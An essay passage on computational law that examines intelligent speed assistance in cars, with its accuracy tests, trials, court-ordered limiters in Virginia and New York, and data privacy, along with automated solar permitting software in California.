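Voter registration deadlines should suit computational law well. They vary from place to place, matter to people who will never hire a lawyer, and have little of the open texture that makes "vehicle" so difficult to interpret. A voter who relies on an old deadline can lose the chance to register on time. Encoding the rules wouldn't prevent every such mistake, because a logic program will also give an outdated answer if nobody enters the new deadline.

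The chatbot's user, though, can't easily tell the bad answers from the good ones. A logic program can display the rule and the date it relied on, so an election official could spot an old deadline and correct it once for everyone. A chatbot can link to the official page, but then the voter has to read and interpret it, which is the job Genesereth wanted the computer to do.

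## Legal advice built into cars and building permits

Every new car sold in the European Union since July 2024 has had intelligent speed assistance (ISA), a simple version of Genesereth's policeman in the backseat. ISA finds the local speed limit and either warns a driver who exceeds it or limits the car's speed. It covers only one of the traveler's questions, but millions of drivers get this legal advice without asking for it.

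### How a car finds the limit

GHSA's *Intelligent Speed Assistance* (ISA), a 2026 guide from the association of American state highway safety offices, explains how the parts work together. A satellite receiver gives the car's position, a digital map supplies the limit for that road, and a camera reads the signs the car passes. The software compares the limit with the car's speed. Passive ISA warns the driver with a sound, a light or a vibration in the steering wheel. Active ISA limits engine power so the car stops gaining speed.

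The legal reasoning is only a comparison of the car's speed with the limit, so getting it right depends almost entirely on whether the car has the right limit. A camera can miss a dirty or hidden sign, or mistake an exit ramp's limit for the highway's. Maps go out of date, and tunnels block satellite signals. Chuck DeWeese, a consultant who co-wrote the guide, tested active ISA on his own pickup truck in early 2026. The system couldn't adjust to the changing limits in school zones and active work zones. When it lost cell coverage, it used a preset maximum or the last limit it had recognized.

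The EU first applied its requirement to new models in July 2022. It extended the rule to all new cars on 7 July 2024, according to *Intelligent Speed Assistance mandatory on all new cars from Sunday 7 July*, a comment from the RAC, a British motoring organization. Manufacturers can choose between a warning and active speed control. The driver can override speed control by pressing the accelerator, or switch the whole system off for the journey, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

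ISA became mandatory in Northern Ireland in July 2024, but not in Great Britain. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) mistakenly applies that date to the whole UK. The EU rule took effect after Brexit and so never bound manufacturers in Great Britain, according to the UK government's *Mandating vehicle safety technologies in GB type approval* (2026). In July 2026 the government decided to require ISA there too. New vehicle types will have to comply 12 months after the legislation comes into force, according to Road Safety GB's *Government confirms plan to mandate new vehicle safety technologies* (2026).

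Neither the British proposal nor the American guide lets drivers blame the device. A driver who trusts a display of 40 mph on a 30 mph road can still get a ticket. The state requires manufacturers to show drivers the limit but doesn't vouch for the accuracy of the displays, which would be hard to do given how often they are wrong.

### Accuracy where the limit changes

Thatcham Research, a British organization that rates vehicles for insurers, tested three cars on real roads and published the results in June 2026. EU approval depends on the share of the distance over which the car displays the correct speed limit. The worst car scored 91.3% on that measure and the best 98.39%. Thatcham also checked whether the display was right each time the limit changed. On that measure, the worst car scored 74.3% and the best 90.3%.

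One drive can produce both kinds of figure. Suppose a car travels 40 miles and the limit changes 20 times. At five of the changes, the car misses the new sign and displays the wrong limit for the next 0.7 miles. The display is wrong for 3.5 miles in total, so it is about 91% accurate by distance, but it is correct at only 15 of the 20 changes, or 75%.

The distance score gives a car credit for long stretches where the driver already knows the limit. Genesereth's traveler, who can't find a sign on an unfamiliar road, needs the car to be right just after the limit changes. But counting changes gives an error that lasts a few seconds the same weight as one that lasts for miles, and three cars are too few to estimate how well ISA works across the market. Still, drivers are most likely to need help when the limit changes, and even the best car failed at about one in ten changes.

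All three cars sometimes displayed limits that don't exist in British law, including 5, 15 and 100 mph. Adding a little more law to the software would fix this particular fault. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham, recommends that manufacturers filter out any reading that isn't a recognized limit in the country where they sell the car. False readings do more harm when the manufacturer has connected ISA to adaptive cruise control, since the car may then brake or accelerate sharply.

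Thatcham expects drivers who see repeated mistakes to switch ISA off. A driver can often catch a mistake by reading the sign, while the walker with the orchid has no way of telling that her phone is wrong.

### Whether drivers slow down

The best evidence that ISA reduces speeding comes from vehicles whose drivers had to use it. In 2022 New York City installed active ISA in about 500 of its own vehicles. Drivers couldn't turn it off, though they could press a button to suspend it for 15 seconds in an emergency. The US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center analyzed 270 of the vehicles and, according to GHSA's summary, found that time spent driving more than 11 mph over the limit fell by 64%. The reduction was about 50% on streets with a 25 mph limit and 82% on roads with a 50 mph limit, and habitual speeders improved about as much as everyone else.

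London has required active ISA on new buses since 2019, and more than 4,500 buses with the equipment have entered service. The city's transport authority reports that in 20 mph zones, buses used to spend 15–19% of the time above the limit and now spend 1–3%.

Bus drivers and city employees have to accept the equipment their employer chooses, but private drivers are less willing. In a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, more than 60% of drivers found passive ISA acceptable and about half accepted active ISA. Only a third supported a system that intervenes at 1 or 2 mph over the limit, and support rose when the threshold was 10 mph. DeWeese also preferred a higher threshold in his truck. At 2 mph over, he kept checking the speedometer, which he found distracting. He was much happier after he moved the threshold to 5 mph over on local roads and 10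 on interstates. Like the West Point students who wrote ticketing programs, he had to choose a tolerance that the statute doesn't specify.

European trials of passive and active ISA found large reductions in speeding, but these largely vanished when researchers removed the systems or switched them off. American trials with young drivers and repeat offenders had similar results. If drivers had been speeding mainly because they didn't know the limits, they would probably have remembered at least those on their regular routes. More likely, many of them knew the limit and exceeded it anyway, out of habit or because they were late. Genesereth promised only to help with "information problems", and ordinary speeding is often not caused by a lack of information.

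GHSA's guide is useful but not neutral, because the SteerSafe Partnership, a coalition formed by the device makers LifeSafer and Smart Start, helped pay for it. The evidence on speeding comes mostly from public agencies and academic research, but the guide's estimate of lives saved deserves more suspicion. It applies to the United States a 2005 projection that universal active ISA would prevent 37% of fatal crashes, or 59% with more advanced features, and concludes that 14,000 to 22,000 fatal crashes would be prevented each year. Yet the guide attributes only 10,541 fatal crashes to speeding in 2023. Official figures probably miss some speeding, and lower speeds can make other crashes survivable, but these effects would have to account for a large gap.

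### Speed limiters as a penalty

American states have mostly used active ISA on people with bad driving records. On 1 July 2026, Virginia became the first to run a statewide program. WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders* describes a launch demonstration in which the driver pressed the accelerator to the floor. An alarm sounded, and the car stayed at 25 mph on one street and 45 on another.

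News accounts differ on whether a judge has to order the device. Under the Virginia General Assembly's (2025) act, a judge may order it for reckless driving instead of suspending the driver's license. If the driver went faster than 100 mph, the judge must either suspend the license or order the device for between 60 days and six months. Drivers who accumulate too many demerit points can choose between a 90-day suspension and nine months with the device, and must take a driver improvement course in either case.

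Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, Hurd (2026) reports in *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* that about 100 Virginia drivers had received devices by early November. Some of them complained that the device placed the car on the wrong road. Because of this error, a car on a 65 mph highway might be unable to accelerate past the 35 mph limit of a parallel street. The device can't apply the brakes, but losing power in fast traffic is still dangerous. With passive ISA, the same error would only display the wrong speed limit on the dashboard.

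Virginia's device does have an override that lets drivers exceed the limit by 5 mph for 30 seconds, twice each time they start the car. That would do little for the man in Genesereth's example who is speeding his pregnant wife to the hospital. Using the override twice would get him 440 feet closer than driving at the limit.

New York's law works more mechanically. Public.Law's *N.Y. Vehicle & Traffic Law Section 1642-B* reproduces the statute, which authorizes New York City to require a device after 16 speed camera violations in a school speed zone within 12 months. All 16 must involve the same vehicle and have reached a final decision. The city must then order the vehicle's owner to install ISA on it, and generally on any other vehicles the owner has, regardless of who was driving. The owner can contest the order but can't reopen the 16 violations. The first order lasts one year, the second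 two years and the third three years, while a fourth has no fixed end.

The city hasn't started the program. The state law only permits it, and the City Council still has to pass a local law. In late October the city's transportation commissioner wouldn't commit to a start date, Sussman (2026) reported in *DOT Still Doesn't Know When It Will Launch the 'Stop Super Speeder'*. A month later most council members had not signed on to the bill, according to Kuntzman's (2026) *Cycle of Rage*, an opinion column that favors it.

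Nine American jurisdictions had laws of this kind by July 2026, according to the campaign group Families for Safe Streets in *A Record-Breaking Year* (2026): the District of Columbia, Virginia, Washington State, Arizona, Georgia, Hawaii, Illinois, Maryland and New York. Hurd adds New Mexico. Boleman (2026), in *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers*, reports that Georgia's governor vetoed that state's bill. The veto probably concerned an earlier bill, because the Office of the Lieutenant Governor of Georgia (2026) listed the current one among those the governor signed on 6 May. The group counted laws rather than working programs, so its list includes Washington State, whose program doesn't begin until 2029.

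### The car that reports its driver

The court-ordered devices are harsher than the reporting car Genesereth imagined in 2021, because his driver could still decide that being on time was worth the fine, and a Virginia driver with a limiter can't. But his car would monitor everyone, while Virginia's device goes only to people whom a court has convicted or who have collected too many points.

A device that prevents speeding can also report on drivers. Under the Code of Virginia's *Establishment of Intelligent Speed Assistance Program; penalty*, the device must keep an electronic log and be able to send its data within 24 hours to the state commission that runs the program. New York's statute is stricter about privacy. The city may use the data only to check that owners are complying, must destroy it when the order ends, and can't let courts use it for anything else. Drivers in Virginia and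 New York could therefore have quite different reasons to worry about monitoring, even if their devices were identical.

Insurers' tracking programs come closer to Genesereth's running balance of fines and charges. But they typically score hard braking, mileage and late-night trips, most of which are legal. Because they price risk rather than apply the law, a careful driver who works night shifts may pay more than one who speeds a little in the daytime.

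A driverless car has to apply traffic law itself, with no driver to notice a mistake. The rule against driving into a closed road is very clear, but cones and police officers can change what is legal on a stretch of road before anyone updates the map. DeWeese's truck couldn't adjust to work zones either, but he was there to read the signs and slow down.

### From design software to instant permits

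Buildings are an easier subject because they don't move and their designers describe them in detail before construction. In Project CALC, a Stanford project led by Surden, researchers tried to add building code checks to the design software architects already used. An architect who drew a corridor too narrow for the code could have found out while still working on the design. The project ended for lack of funds before it could show whether architects would have wanted this kind of help.

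Genesereth returned to building rules with his permitting company, Symbium. Its software checks home-energy projects against the rules and supports instant permits in California cities. A 2022 state law, Senate Bill 379, has created demand for such software by requiring most cities and counties to offer automated online permits for home solar systems of up to 38.4 kilowatts.

In outline, a contractor applying for a solar panel permit enters the address, which determines whose rules apply, and then describes the panels, the inverter that converts their current for household use, and the home's existing electrical equipment. The software checks the description against each requirement. If the project passes, the contractor pays the fee and gets the permit without waiting for a plan reviewer. A city inspector still visits after the installation.

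A common rule from the National Electrical Code, the model for California's own code, is an example of the kind of check involved. A metal bar inside the home's electrical panel distributes current to the circuits. The rating of the main breaker plus 125% of the inverter's output current can't exceed 120% of the bar's rating. For a 200-amp bar, the maximum is 240 amps, so a 200-amp main breaker leaves 40 amps for solar. A 32-amp inverter just passes, because 125% of 32 is 40, but a 40-amp inverter fails because 125% of 40 is 50.

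The software can use the same rule for legal planning. Replacing the main breaker with a 175-amp one leaves 65 amps, so the larger inverter passes, provided the house can manage with the smaller breaker. Nothing in this calculation is vague, and most of the numbers are printed on the equipment. But the rule applies only if the solar breaker is at the opposite end of the bar from the main supply. The software relies on the contractor to report this correctly, so the inspector still has to check it.

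Other questions fall outside the system. Software can't determine from a form whether a roof is rotten. City staff still review projects that are too large or unusual for the automated process, as well as anything that calls for an official's judgment, such as whether an addition suits the neighborhood.

An instant permit is less embedded than Project CALC would have been. The contractor already knows that the job needs a permit and goes to a website to get one, much as a taxpayer opens TurboTax. But unlike a speed display, the website's answer has an official effect, because an approval allows the contractor to start work. A wrong approval is therefore more serious than a wrong number on a dashboard, though the city may catch it at inspection.

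Symbium's figures for the hours it has saved are the company's own. City records would be better evidence, especially a comparison of inspection failure rates between instantly permitted installations and those reviewed by staff.
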